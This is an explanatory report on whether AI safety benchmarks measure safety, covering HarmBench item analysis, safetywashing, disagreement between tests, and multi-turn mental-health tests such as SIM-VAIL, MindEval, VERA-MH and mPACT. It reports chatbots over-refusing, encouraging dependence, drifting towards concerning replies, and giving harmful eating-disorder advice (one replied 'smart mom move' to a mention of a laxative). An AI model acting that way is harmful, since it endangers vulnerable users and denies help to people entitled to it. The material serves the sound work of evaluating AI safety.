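A plain percentage treats all questions alike. Item response theory instead estimates an ability for each test-taker, along with a difficulty for each question and its discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Here the test-takers are language models, and "ability" means a tendency to refuse harmful requests. In the basic version, the probability that a model passes an item is:

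P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. Take a model with an ability of 1 and items with a discrimination of 1. The model has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of passing one of difficulty 2. If the discrimination is 2, the chances are 88% and 12%.

Separating difficulty from ability matters because uneven results don't by themselves show that a test measures several things. If most models refuse a blunt request for a bomb recipe but comply when the request is part of a short story, the story items might simply be harder. But if some models do well on blunt requests and badly on stories while others do the reverse, no single ranking by ability can explain the results, and the statistical model needs a second ability, or dimension.

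Stewart and colleagues fitted versions with different numbers of dimensions to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a version gave to the actual result. Lower scores are better. The best version with one dimension scored 0.322. A version with three dimensions, for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text, scored 0.258. Roughly speaking, it gave the actual result a typical probability of 77% instead of 72%. It did better on all five random splits of the data, even though it had fewer quantities to estimate.

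The result is good evidence that one dimension is too few, but it doesn't show how many there are, because a version with seven, one for each of HarmBench's harm categories, did about as well (0.255).

Much of the trouble comes from the copyright items, which make up 100 of HarmBench's 400. Ability on direct requests correlated strongly with ability on embedded requests (0.785), but both correlated less with ability on copyright items (0.451 and 0.603). Stewart and colleagues plausibly suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it identifies a request as harmful.

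When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but the difference was far smaller (0.278 against 0.293). It might be smaller still, because they used a simpler one-dimensional version here than the one that scored 0.322. The charity could therefore fix the largest known problem by ignoring the copyright items, if it can get results by category. The remaining items come closer to measuring one thing, though that thing may not matter on a support line.

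### Comparing developers on equal terms

The second part of the audit looks for differential item functioning, in which test-takers from two groups have the same estimated ability but different chances of passing an item. Here, the groups are models from different developers. In a school maths test, for example, a word problem about cricket scores may be easier for a pupil who follows cricket than for an equally good mathematician who doesn't, so it partly measures knowledge of cricket.

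Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and checked, within each band, whether one developer's models passed an item more often. To set a threshold, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer had no effect. They flagged an item only if the gap between developers was larger than chance would produce on any item in the test.

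When the researchers matched all models on a single ability, 13 items differed between the two developers. When they matched models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one item still differed. With a second statistical method, the counts were 17 and two.

Suppose, for example, that a quarter of a test is about copyright. One developer's models refuse 90% of dangerous requests and 50% of copyright requests, while another's refuse 80% of each. Both developers' models score 80% overall, so a tester who matches models by total score would treat them as equally able. The first developer's models would then look suspiciously good for their ability on a typical dangerous request. Matching on dangerous requests alone would remove this anomaly, which comes from using the total score and not from unfair items. A developer that writes its own test could therefore gain an advantage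 through the mix of items, even if every item is fair.

The drop from 13 items to one doesn't prove that the developers' models are otherwise alike. Stewart and colleagues warn that the separate ability estimates are based on the same items they are used to check, and can absorb real differences between developers. Their stricter threshold also leaves out some detail. A looser one flagged 94 of the 398 usable items under the single score and 50 after the split, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. Two groups can also differ in safety even when no items are flagged. Models available only through their developers had a higher average score than open-weight models (0.776 against 0.507), yet no item met the stricter threshold in that comparison.

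The 81 models are the ones HELM happened to include, and the newest, such as GPT-5.1, date from November 2025. Models from the same developer share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide less evidence than 21 unrelated ones would. The results also depend on HELM's judge models and its strict definition of a pass, and Stewart and colleagues haven't repeated the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring. Microsoft's leaderboard uses HarmBench's own evaluators, so the findings may not apply to it exactly, although its version also includes copyright items.

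Google funded the work, and three of the eight authors are Google employees. The pool included six Google models, but the researchers compared only developers with at least eight models, which excluded Google and left two of its rivals. Google's involvement is a conflict of interest, though it is hard to see how the main finding helps the company. The data and code are public, so researchers with no connection to Google could repeat the analysis.

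### Safety scores that track general capability

A safety test can also measure a single thing other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety scores largely measured capability, meaning general knowledge and reasoning. They ran 12 capability tests on 26 chat models and combined the results into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking by capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

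| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with a clear answer | Reading a passage about people from different social groups | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage doesn't settle the answer | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
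| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. By this measure, ETHICS and TruthfulQA rank models by capability about as well as a capability test does. A developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these tests as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. The finding for ETHICS is more credible because two of the researchers, Basart and Hendrycks, had helped create that test.

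A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A model that understands more may well be better at noticing that a message about a sister is really about suicide. But the charity probably already knows which candidate is more capable, and a score that repeats this information shouldn't count again as evidence of safety. Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation isn't a sign of quality either; a test that produced random numbers would have one.

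### Whether tests with the same label agree

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared safety tests with one another as well as with capability tests. They reasoned that two tests of refusal should rank models in roughly the same order (convergent validity), and that a test of refusal should agree less with a test of something else (discriminant validity).

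The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, according to the paper that introduced it. Then they dropped four benchmarks as saturated and four more because scores depended too much on whether models formatted their answers correctly. They compared the model rankings from each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

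Results from capability tests with the same label agreed consistently, but those from safety tests often didn't. Correlations among refusal tests, among bias tests, and among tests of safety detection (recognising unsafe content) varied widely and were frequently near zero or negative. A buyer who chose a model by one refusal test could therefore have made a quite different choice using another.

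An analysis of individual items supported this. Desai and colleagues used item response theory to predict results on pairs of tests, first assuming one ability shared by both tests and then a separate ability for each. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate abilities improved predictions by only 0.012 for two capability tests with the same label and by 0.032 for two safety tests with the same label. The improvement for the safety tests is still small, so the evidence from rankings is more striking.

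### A bias score closer to reasoning

BBQ, one of the five datasets in HELM Safety, can be used to score models on both bias and accuracy. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score correlated more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias (difference in average correlation 0.15, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Labelling the accuracy score as a bias result can therefore mislead readers, and it is often the only bias result that developers report when they release a model.

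In one BBQ-style question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't include enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at drawing conclusions from a text, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

This explanation may be incomplete. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do slightly worse on BBQ's ambiguous questions and much better on those with a clear answer, so the clear questions may account for most of the link with reasoning. This is only a guess, because the two teams tested different models and may have scored BBQ differently. A buyer can avoid the problem by asking for separate results on the two kinds of question.

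### The effect of scoring format

Desai and colleagues then looked at scoring formats: multiple choice, short answers that must match a reference exactly, and free replies scored by a judge model. For tests of refusal, reasoning and comprehension, they estimated how well a shared format and a shared concept each predicted agreement between two tests. Both predicted agreement, but format had about twice the effect (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped tests only by whether a judge model scored them, the effect of format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

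The multiple-choice version of SGBench, a refusal test, produced a ranking of models closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from free-reply refusal tests. This makes some sense, since picking "I should decline" from a list is a different task from declining a request. Two free-reply tests with similar judge models could likewise agree for reasons that have little to do with safety, for example if the judges reward length or a caring tone. The study didn't test for these effects.

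The labels did distinguish separate abilities in one important case, refusal and over-refusal. Models that scored well on refusal tended to score badly on avoiding over-refusal, and treating these two kinds of test as measures of separate abilities gave a larger improvement (0.062) than doing so for any other pair. OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, was also much closer to other over-refusal tests than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The trade-off in the charity's scorecard, where Model A refused more of everything, therefore seems to be common. An organisation that selects only on refusal is likely to get a model that turns away people it should have helped.

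These findings all come from single-turn tests. Desai and colleagues excluded multi-turn tests to limit the computing required, along with tests that need human scoring. The findings give the charity a reason to doubt that two multi-turn tests of crisis support would agree, but no direct evidence of whether they would.

The researchers repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024 and got similar results. They also compared their results with HELM's published results, but only three models appeared in both sets. They have released their data. Several of them work at Microsoft, which sells and ranks models, and the project's funders include OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. None of these companies has an obvious reason to want safety tests to look unreliable, though a developer with a poor score might benefit from the paper.

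### The case that safety has many sides

Weak agreement between safety tests doesn't necessarily mean that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this, and compare safety to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. Each sign matters in its own right and they needn't rise and fall together, so a weak correlation between two of them wouldn't show that either measurement was wrong.

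Two refusal tests could similarly both be accurate and still give a model different scores. One might use requests for weapons instructions and the other requests for insults, and a developer might have trained its model to be strict about the first and relaxed about the second. What counts as safe also depends on the users and the setting, far more than what counts as correct arithmetic does. Researchers who hold this view would expect low correlations between safety tests, and would think that requiring high ones means requiring every test to measure the same narrow thing.

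This is a good defence of the individual tests, but it doesn't help a buyer who wants to use one of them to measure overall safety. If refusal has many aspects, a high score on one is weak evidence about the others, and the buyer has to find out which aspect each test covers. The defence also works better for tests that were designed as composites. Doctors chose the five Apgar signs because each is informative about the baby's condition. HELM Safety combines five existing datasets, and nobody has shown that a quarter of HarmBench should concern copyright.

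The results on format are harder to explain by differences in coverage. If tests disagreed only because they covered different aspects of safety, it shouldn't matter so much whether a judge model did the scoring. The effect could be legitimate, since free replies may show what a model does and multiple choice only what it recognises. Some of it could equally come from the judge models' preferences. Separating these explanations would require testing the same requests in several formats with several judges, including humans.

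### What an average hides in mental health

Mental health provides a concrete example of a many-sided subject inside a single score. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 scoring criteria written by clinicians, according to Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in the journal *BMJ Mental Health*, reports that 332 of these conversations concern mental health. They have an uneven mix of subjects:

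| Subject | Share of the 332 conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 26.8% | 89 |
| Suicidal crisis | 4.5% | 15 |
| Eating disorders | 1.5% | 5 |
| Psychosis | 0.9% | 3 |

About 15 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations therefore concern a suicidal crisis. If one model averages 0.60 on the benchmark and a second gets the same results except for zeros on all 15, the second model's overall score would be 0.598. Its average for mental health alone would fall by about 0.027, which is easier to see but still small enough to be mistaken for noise. If the charity saw the 15 results separately, it could rule the model out immediately.

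The differences measured in the article are small. Across the systems it covers, estimated mental health scores ranged from 0.034 below the overall scores to 0.047 above them, based on a sample of 500 conversations. Differences this small could change the order of two models with similar scores, but they don't show that any model is good at medicine and terrible at mental health. The mix of subjects is the stronger reason for concern, because a mental health average that is mostly about other conditions could look reassuring even if a model handled crises badly.

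The article recommends that benchmarks report results by subject and type of failure, and compare those results with human experts' performance. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) does part of this by offering a clinician-reviewed mental health subset of HealthBench as a separate test.

Scoring the crisis conversations separately stops the rest of the test from diluting them, but there are still only 15. If a clinician judged all 15 of a model's replies acceptable, and the charity treated them as a random sample, it could say with 95% confidence only that the model's failure rate was below about 18%. To bring that limit down to 1%, it would need about 300 crisis conversations with no failures.

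## Tests that simulate long conversations

The charity can't test models on hundreds of people in danger to see which does the least harm, so the practical alternative is a multi-turn test with a simulated user. Such tests can find failures that a single prompt can't produce, such as a chatbot that agrees a little more with a false belief each time the user mentions it. Nearly all the tests described here concern mental health, so their results may not hold for long conversations about other subjects.

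### How a multi-turn test runs

The evaluator first writes personas, which are descriptions of the people the simulated user will play. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL that builds its personas from two lists. The first has five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. The second has six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as agreement with a belief, permission to do something risky, or a replacement for human company. Pairing each vulnerability with each want gives 30 personas. One persona is depressed, has been cancelling plans and skipping therapy, and keeps checking whether it is all right to take a break from treatment.

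*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) uses longer descriptions. Each of its 50 simulated patients has a set of personal details and a four-paragraph life story that leads up to the present symptoms. Without the life stories, the patients often relied on a small set of generic events.

A language model then reads the persona and writes the user's messages. SIM-VAIL uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and instructs it to steer the chatbot towards a failure without revealing that aim. It may not ask for methods of self-harm, so the chatbot can't pass simply by refusing an obviously forbidden request. MindEval's simulated patients only play their parts. A simulated user that tries to cause failures will find more of them in fewer conversations, but the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to how often the chatbot fails in ordinary use. The University of Oxford, one of the institutions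 behind SIM-VAIL, warns against reading the results as estimates of how often harm occurs in practice.

The simulated user adapts to each reply, so a developer can't train a model on the exact messages in advance. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on assessing chatbots' mental health safety, points out that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as a test once developers have trained models on it.

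The evaluator also decides what the model under test knows. SIM-VAIL tests each model through an API, without the memory features and extra safeguards of a consumer app. MindEval gives the model a role and some information about the patient. A support line would not have this information about an anonymous texter, so MindEval is closer to a test of an AI therapist than of the charity's service.

SIM-VAIL's stopping rule ends a conversation after ten turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it, or earlier if the simulated user judges that the chatbot has already failed. Stopping early saves money, but the evaluator doesn't see whether the chatbot would have corrected itself.

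Finally, a judge model scores either each turn or the whole conversation. Scoring by turn shows where the conversation went wrong, but in SIM-VAIL the judge sees only one message and one reply at a time. The reply "That sounds like a good plan" can be harmless or alarming, depending on a plan the user may have described several messages earlier. A judge that reads the whole conversation can use that context, but a single score doesn't show when the trouble began. SIM-VAIL uses both methods, and a conversation's average turn score correlated strongly (0.87) with its overall score.

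### Exposure and drift

Longer conversations can be more dangerous for two different reasons. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of a serious failure on every turn, whatever came before. The chance of at least one failure in *n* turns is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

If a model has an independent 0.2% chance of failing on each turn, the chance of at least one failure is 3.9% over 20 turns and 33% over 200. This effect is exposure: the model is no worse on the last turn than on the first, but the user has had more chances to run into a failure. With drift, the chance of failure per turn rises as the conversation goes on, perhaps because the model has begun to adopt the user's views.

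The table compares a constant chance with one that starts at the same level and rises by 0.02 percentage points per turn:

| Length of conversation | At least one failure, constant chance | At least one failure, rising chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 20 turns | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| 200 turns | 33% | 99% |

A short test is bad at distinguishing the two kinds of model. An evaluator comparing one of each in ten-turn conversations would need nearly 5,000 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference in their failure rates. By 200 turns, that difference is very large.

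The charity has reason to care which effect it is dealing with, because shortening conversations lowers the risk only if the chance of failure rises as a conversation goes on. Suppose it splits 200 turns into ten conversations of 20 turns, and the model starts each one afresh. The total risk stays at 33% if the chance of failure is constant, but falls from 99% to 54% if the chance rises, because it returns to its starting level with each new conversation. Starting afresh can also be dangerous, because the model would no longer have any record that the person had mentioned suicide the night before.

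The formula for exposure also assumes that every user faces the same risk. If one user in ten had a 2% chance of a failure per turn and the others had none, the average would still be 0.2%. Over 200 turns, nearly all of the vulnerable users would experience a failure and nobody else would. A test with many personas can reveal this if the evaluator reports the results for each persona separately.

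### Whether risk rises during a conversation

Weilnhammer and colleagues ran SIM-VAIL on nine models: two each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and one from Meta. Each model talked with each of the 30 personas three times, for a total of 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. The judge rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores rose as conversations went on, and rose fastest for personas with mania or psychosis and when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or to hear that an extreme mental state was admirable. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: little risk throughout, gradual escalation, a lasting jump after the first turn, and a rise followed by recovery. These patterns overlap (0.32 on a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups), so they are better treated as descriptions than as distinct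 types.

A rising average isn't enough to show drift, partly because of the stopping rule. To compare conversations of different lengths, the researchers repeated the last score for each missing turn. If a conversation stopped after a failure on turn four, they counted that bad score again for turns five to ten. The average could therefore rise even if every turn carried the same risk. The main statistical test of the rise seems to have used the filled-in scores too, because its 7,289 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated from them) exceed the number of real turns.

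An anonymous reviewer objected to this method, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*. In response, the researchers extended the conversations that had stopped early to ten turns and scored them again. Scores changed only modestly on the added turns, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same pattern, which answers the objection well. The result is also some evidence against pure exposure. If each turn were an independent risk, scores should have fallen back after a failure, but chatbots that had started to behave badly tended to continue.

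Two experiments looked at why. The researchers took 482 conversations in which a chatbot's reply had scored 7 or more, replaced the first such reply with a safer one, and continued both versions with the same model. After the safer reply, the chatbot's behaviour was less concerning for at least the next five turns. A model's earlier replies therefore affect its later behaviour, which is one way that drift could happen. The effect was small, however. In an earlier run of the analysis, included in the review file, the difference on the ten-point scale was 0.68 points on the next reply and 0.42 points on the fifth.

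In the other experiment, the researchers rewrote the user's message just before the bad reply to make it calmer and more open to help. The chatbot's next reply was much less likely to be concerning, and the statistical evidence for this was far stronger. The chatbots were clearly responding to what the user had just said, and SIM-VAIL's simulated users are built to keep pressing the chatbot. Much of the rise in risk may therefore come from the users' messages becoming more provocative.

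SIM-VAIL is good evidence that risk can build up over ten turns between a persistent user and a chatbot that goes along with them. It can't show whether the model would respond worse to the same message on turn ten than on turn one. An evaluator could test this by inserting an identical message at different points in otherwise similar conversations.

*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) also found that the simulated user's behaviour affected the results. It tested three models with 50 simulated patients over up to 20 turns, counting subtle failures such as promising that everything would be fine, taking responsibility for the patient, or acting as a clinician. The pressure on the model either followed a preset course or adapted to the model's replies. Both methods produced failures at similar rates, but the first failure came after about five turns on average with adaptive pressure, compared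 with about nine with preset pressure.

These averages don't establish drift, although the study's title suggests it. If a model had a small, constant chance of failing on each turn, its first failures within a 20-turn limit would be spread almost evenly and occur around turn ten on average. To show drift, an evaluator would need to check whether, among conversations with no violation so far, the chance of one rises from turn to turn. The averages do show that a test stopping after five turns would miss many failures, especially if its simulated user follows a script.

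In MindEval, which covers longer conversations, Pombal and colleagues tested 12 models, all of which averaged below 4 on a scale from 1 (worst) to 6 (best). Larger models and those that reason at length before replying didn't reliably do better. Scores were lower for patients with severe symptoms, and lower over 40 turns than over 20. The drop over 40 turns is a reason not to rely on short tests, but its cause is unclear. The judge scores each conversation as a whole, so models might have scored lower because they got worse as the conversation went on or because they had twice as many chances to make a mistake that lowered their scores. Scoring the first and second halves of the 40-turn conversations separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

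*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) used a cleaner design, although it tested capability rather than safety. The researchers split the instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving maths problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when the models received the full instructions at once. The models did nearly as well with all the pieces in a single message as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem. They often guessed too early what the user wanted and failed to abandon the guess.

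People on a support line also reveal information gradually. A model that initially treats a conversation as being about a family quarrel might continue to do so when later messages suggest a risk of suicide. This seems plausible, but Laban and colleagues didn't test it, and a model could be bad at revising its code and still detect danger. A mental health test could borrow their method by comparing a model's response to warning signs spread over several turns with its response to the same signs in one message.

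### Differences that an average score hides

In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), while Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, except for xAI's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also played the simulated user and scored the individual turns, which could have favoured it, but it still had the lowest score when OpenAI's GPT-5 did both. All nine models are now at least a year old, so a buyer can learn more from how their results varied than from their ranking.

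The results varied a lot by persona. The two Grok models behaved much like the rest with simulated OCD users, but far worse with simulated manic users. A charity whose users mostly have anxious, repetitive worries could find little difference between models that are far apart in the overall ranking. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that rankings can mislead unless they show which users a model fails, what those users wanted, and when in the conversation it fails them.

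The judge scored 13 kinds of behaviour relevant to mental health, including encouraging dependence, playing down symptoms and giving unsafe medical advice. A single underlying factor accounted for 62% of the variation in these scores, and the next largest for less than 9%. This might mean that models that fail in one way usually fail in others. But the same judge gave all the ratings for a conversation, and a bad overall impression could have made them all worse, as happens with human examiners. The study doesn't show how much of the shared factor comes from the chatbots and how much from the judge.

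MindEval averages five scores, which can hide a serious failure in one of them: clinical competence, ethical conduct, understanding of the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and problems typical of AI, such as wordy or unnatural replies. If a model's ethical conduct fell from 5 to 2 and nothing else changed, its average would fall by only 0.6. The average would fall by the same amount if extremely long-winded replies lowered the last score from 5 to 2. Unethical conduct is clearly worse for a support line, so the charity should look at the five scores separately. Pombal and colleagues all work at Sword Health, a health technology company that might benefit if general-purpose chatbots looked inadequate for therapy. This is a reason to check the rubric, which they have published along with their code and the psychologists' ratings.

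VERA-MH is the closest match to the charity's needs, because it deals specifically with suicide risk. Like the other tests, it has a simulator that produces conversations and a judge model that applies a rubric, which clinicians developed. According to the comparison of existing tests by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, an earlier version of the SIM-VAIL study, VERA-MH used ten personas and 150 conversations. Its early results covered models from four providers. It scores five things on a four-point scale:

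- whether the chatbot detects the risk
- whether it asks about the risk
- whether it takes appropriate action
- whether it supports the user and works with them
- whether it keeps to safe limits on its role

A model that refuses every upsetting topic would do badly on at least the second and fourth. The model in the earlier example that offered a crisis number would also lose marks for not asking about suicide. VERA-MH therefore avoids the main problem with refusal tests, but it scores whole conversations, so its scores alone can't separate exposure from drift.

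Even with clinicians involved, it isn't always clear what should count as a failure. One reviewer of the SIM-VAIL study pointed out that acknowledging people's feelings and presenting their experiences as normal are basic parts of good therapy for psychosis. Reassuring someone with OCD can reinforce the condition, but most untrained friends would do the same. Weilnhammer and colleagues replied that such responses are a concern only when they reinforce a harmful belief or habit, and that a product used by millions should meet a higher standard than an untrained friend. Both points are reasonable, but this distinction is harder for a judge model to make than whether a chatbot asked about suicide.

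### Whether simulated users are realistic

A simulated user that doesn't write like a real person could make a model look better or worse than it is. Language models tend to write long, tidy messages, for instance, while someone in a crisis may send four words with a typo. When Pombal and colleagues left out the instructions on writing style, their simulated patients wrote messages almost ten times as long as those written by humans.

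To check realism, Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who made 488 ratings of simulated messages. In 80% of the ratings, the doctors gave the message 4 or 5 out of 5, where 4 means "broadly plausible" and 5 means that the message reads as genuine. They called the message clearly artificial in only 1%. The doctors knew that a language model had written the messages, which makes the high ratings more impressive.

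But the doctors rated single messages, which are easier to make realistic than a whole conversation. The rating sheet, in the supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, showed them only a message and the reply to it, and asked whether they could imagine a real person sending that message. Every message could pass this test even if the conversation as a whole was odd. A real person might lose interest, change the subject, or take the chatbot's advice, whereas SIM-VAIL's users keep steering towards their goal. A message can also be plausible but rare. Most of the doctors who described their specialty were family doctors or had no specialty, and none said they were a psychiatrist.

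To compare simulated messages with human ones, Pombal and colleagues had ten psychologists pose as patients from the test's profiles, then had a language model play the same patients. Another model converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style, which the researchers reduced to points on a two-dimensional map. With the full instructions, the simulated messages were on average 40.5 units from the human ones, compared with 63.6 with a one-sentence instruction. Removing only the style instructions made the messages far longer but increased the distance to just 41.6, so the measure seems insensitive to large differences in length. The mapping method is also known to distort distances. In addition, the human messages came from psychologists rather than real patients, and the psychologists may share the test designers' ideas about what patients say.

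Clinicians had mixed opinions about how realistic VERA-MH's simulated users were. This is a reason for caution because the simulated users had to convey suicide risk, which real people often hint at, deny or mention only after a long time.

A simulated conversation can expose a real fault in a model without being fully realistic. For example, a model that encourages a simulated user to stop taking medication has a serious fault, even if few actual users would have pressed it so hard. Realism matters more for estimating how often such faults will occur and for trusting a good result. The charity can therefore give more weight to a bad result than to a good one.

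### Whether judge models agree with clinicians

Clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was safe, which limits how well any judge model can agree with them. The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study also rated the chatbots' replies, and four psychologists rated 60 of MindEval's conversations. The table compares how well they agreed with each other and with the judge model:

| Test and measure of agreement | Between clinicians | Clinician and judge model |
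|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL, correlation of ratings for single replies | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| MindEval, rank correlation across conversations | 0.12 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| MindEval, how often they agreed on which of two models did better with a patient | 53% to 76% | 56% to 77% |

In both tests, the judge model agreed with a clinician about as well as another clinician would, but that is a low standard. Two people choosing at random would agree on the better model about half the time, and one pair of psychologists agreed only slightly more often than that.

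The judge model can be useful even though clinicians' ratings agree only weakly with each other. If two doctors' ratings correlate at 0.41 and their errors are independent, the average rating of a very large panel of doctors would correlate at only √0.41 ≈ 0.64 with one doctor's ratings. The judge model's 0.49 is about 77% of that maximum, which implies that its ratings would correlate at about 0.77 with the panel's average. That is good enough to help compare models over hundreds of conversations, but not to decide whether any one reply was safe. The estimate may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose replies evenly from across the judge's scale, and including many extreme cases tends to increase correlations.

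The doctors saw only single replies, but SIM-VAIL's main results come from scores for whole conversations. To check those scores, Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, rated a third of the conversations, and his ratings agreed fairly well with the judge's (0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement). But he led the study and helped write the personas, so he probably shares many of the assumptions built into the rubric. Ratings of whole conversations by clinicians who had no part in designing the test would be stronger evidence.

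Judge models agree with each other much better. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the SIM-VAIL conversations, its ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Rewording the rubric made almost no difference. VERA-MH's ratings were also stable across judge models. So the results don't depend much on which judge the evaluator chose. But judge models learn from similar text and apply the same rubric, so they could all make the same mistake. If they all preferred a warm tone, for example, changing the judge wouldn't reveal that bias.

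SIM-VAIL also has ties to a developer. Matthew Nour, its senior author, works at Microsoft AI, and Microsoft conducted the doctors' ratings as part of its product development. SIM-VAIL did not test Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. Weilnhammer and colleagues have released the conversations and scores, so an outside group of clinicians could rate the conversations again.

### From forty turns to weeks of use

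Some people talk to a chatbot every night. At 30 messages a night, a person would send 840 in four weeks, 84 times as many as in SIM-VAIL's longest conversation. One of the study's reviewers noted that some users, including in recent tragedies, exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot. The researchers agreed that SIM-VAIL covers only a short period.

A perfect result on a short test doesn't rule out a high chance of failure over that length of time. Suppose a model completes 300 ten-turn conversations, or 3,000 turns, without a serious failure. If the turns were independent, the charity could say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure was below about 0.1% per turn. At exactly 0.1%, a person who sent 840 messages would have a 57% chance of seeing at least one failure. This calculation assumes that the chance of failure stays the same on every turn, so any drift towards less safe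 behaviour would make the figure higher.

Longer simulations would help, but weeks of use differ from a long conversation in more than length. Some products remember facts from earlier sessions or adapt to the user, and tests run through an API generally omit these features. When a conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the product may drop or summarise older parts, which could include a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The developer may also replace the model during those weeks.

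Over several weeks, a user might also sleep less, stop seeing friends or become convinced of a delusion, and the chatbot might have contributed to this. A simulated user can't undergo these changes. If it writes that it feels worse, that is a prediction of what a person would write, based on a persona and the conversation so far. Two people could send the same messages and be in very different danger, so even with transcripts of real conversations, researchers would need to know what happened to the users afterwards.

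The charity can rely less on extrapolation by keeping its conversations close to the tested length. After 20 turns, a volunteer could take over or read the conversation before the model continues. The charity could also run a multi-turn test on its finished service over several simulated nights, with the same memory settings its users would have. One persona in the test could mention suicide on the first night and not again until the fifth.

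## Whether different tests name the same safest model

If the charity picks the model with the best score on one multi-turn test, another reasonable test might have led it to a different model. Desai and colleagues ran many single-turn tests on the same models and found that refusal tests often gave conflicting results. The evidence for longer conversations is patchier, because evaluators have mostly tested different models.

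### One evaluator, three subjects

The clearest evidence comes from mPACT, a set of three benchmarks that mpathic (2026) released in May. Mpathic tested the same models on all three, changing only the subject, from suicide risk to eating disorders to misinformation. Clinicians founded the company, and leading developers pay it to help improve their models.

In mPACT, clinicians play the patients instead of a simulated user. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide risk, each 10 to 15 turns long, and mpathic evaluated six models. Trained clinicians score whether the model detected the risk, interpreted it correctly and responded well, and they can mark both helpful and harmful behaviour in the same reply. Riskier scenarios count for more.

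The leader depended on the subject, as GeekWire reported:

| Subject | Best overall | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious risk and less well with early signs. |
| Eating disorders | Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour | GPT-5.2 was often supportive but was the most likely to give harmful information. |
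| Misinformation | GPT-5.2, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 close behind | Grok 4.1 and Mistral Medium 3 were weakest. |

GPT-5.2 was the best model at avoiding harm in conversations about suicide but the most likely to give harmful information in conversations about eating disorders. A buyer who took the first result as a sign of general caution would have been misled. One plausible reason for the difference is that people tend to present an eating disorder as dieting or discipline, which is less likely to trigger what a model has learned about crises. For example, when a user mentioned adding a laxative to a protein smoothie, one model called it a "smart mom move" and asked for the brand.

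Even on suicide risk alone, the charity would choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 if it wanted the best overall response and GPT-5.2 if it cared only about avoiding harm.

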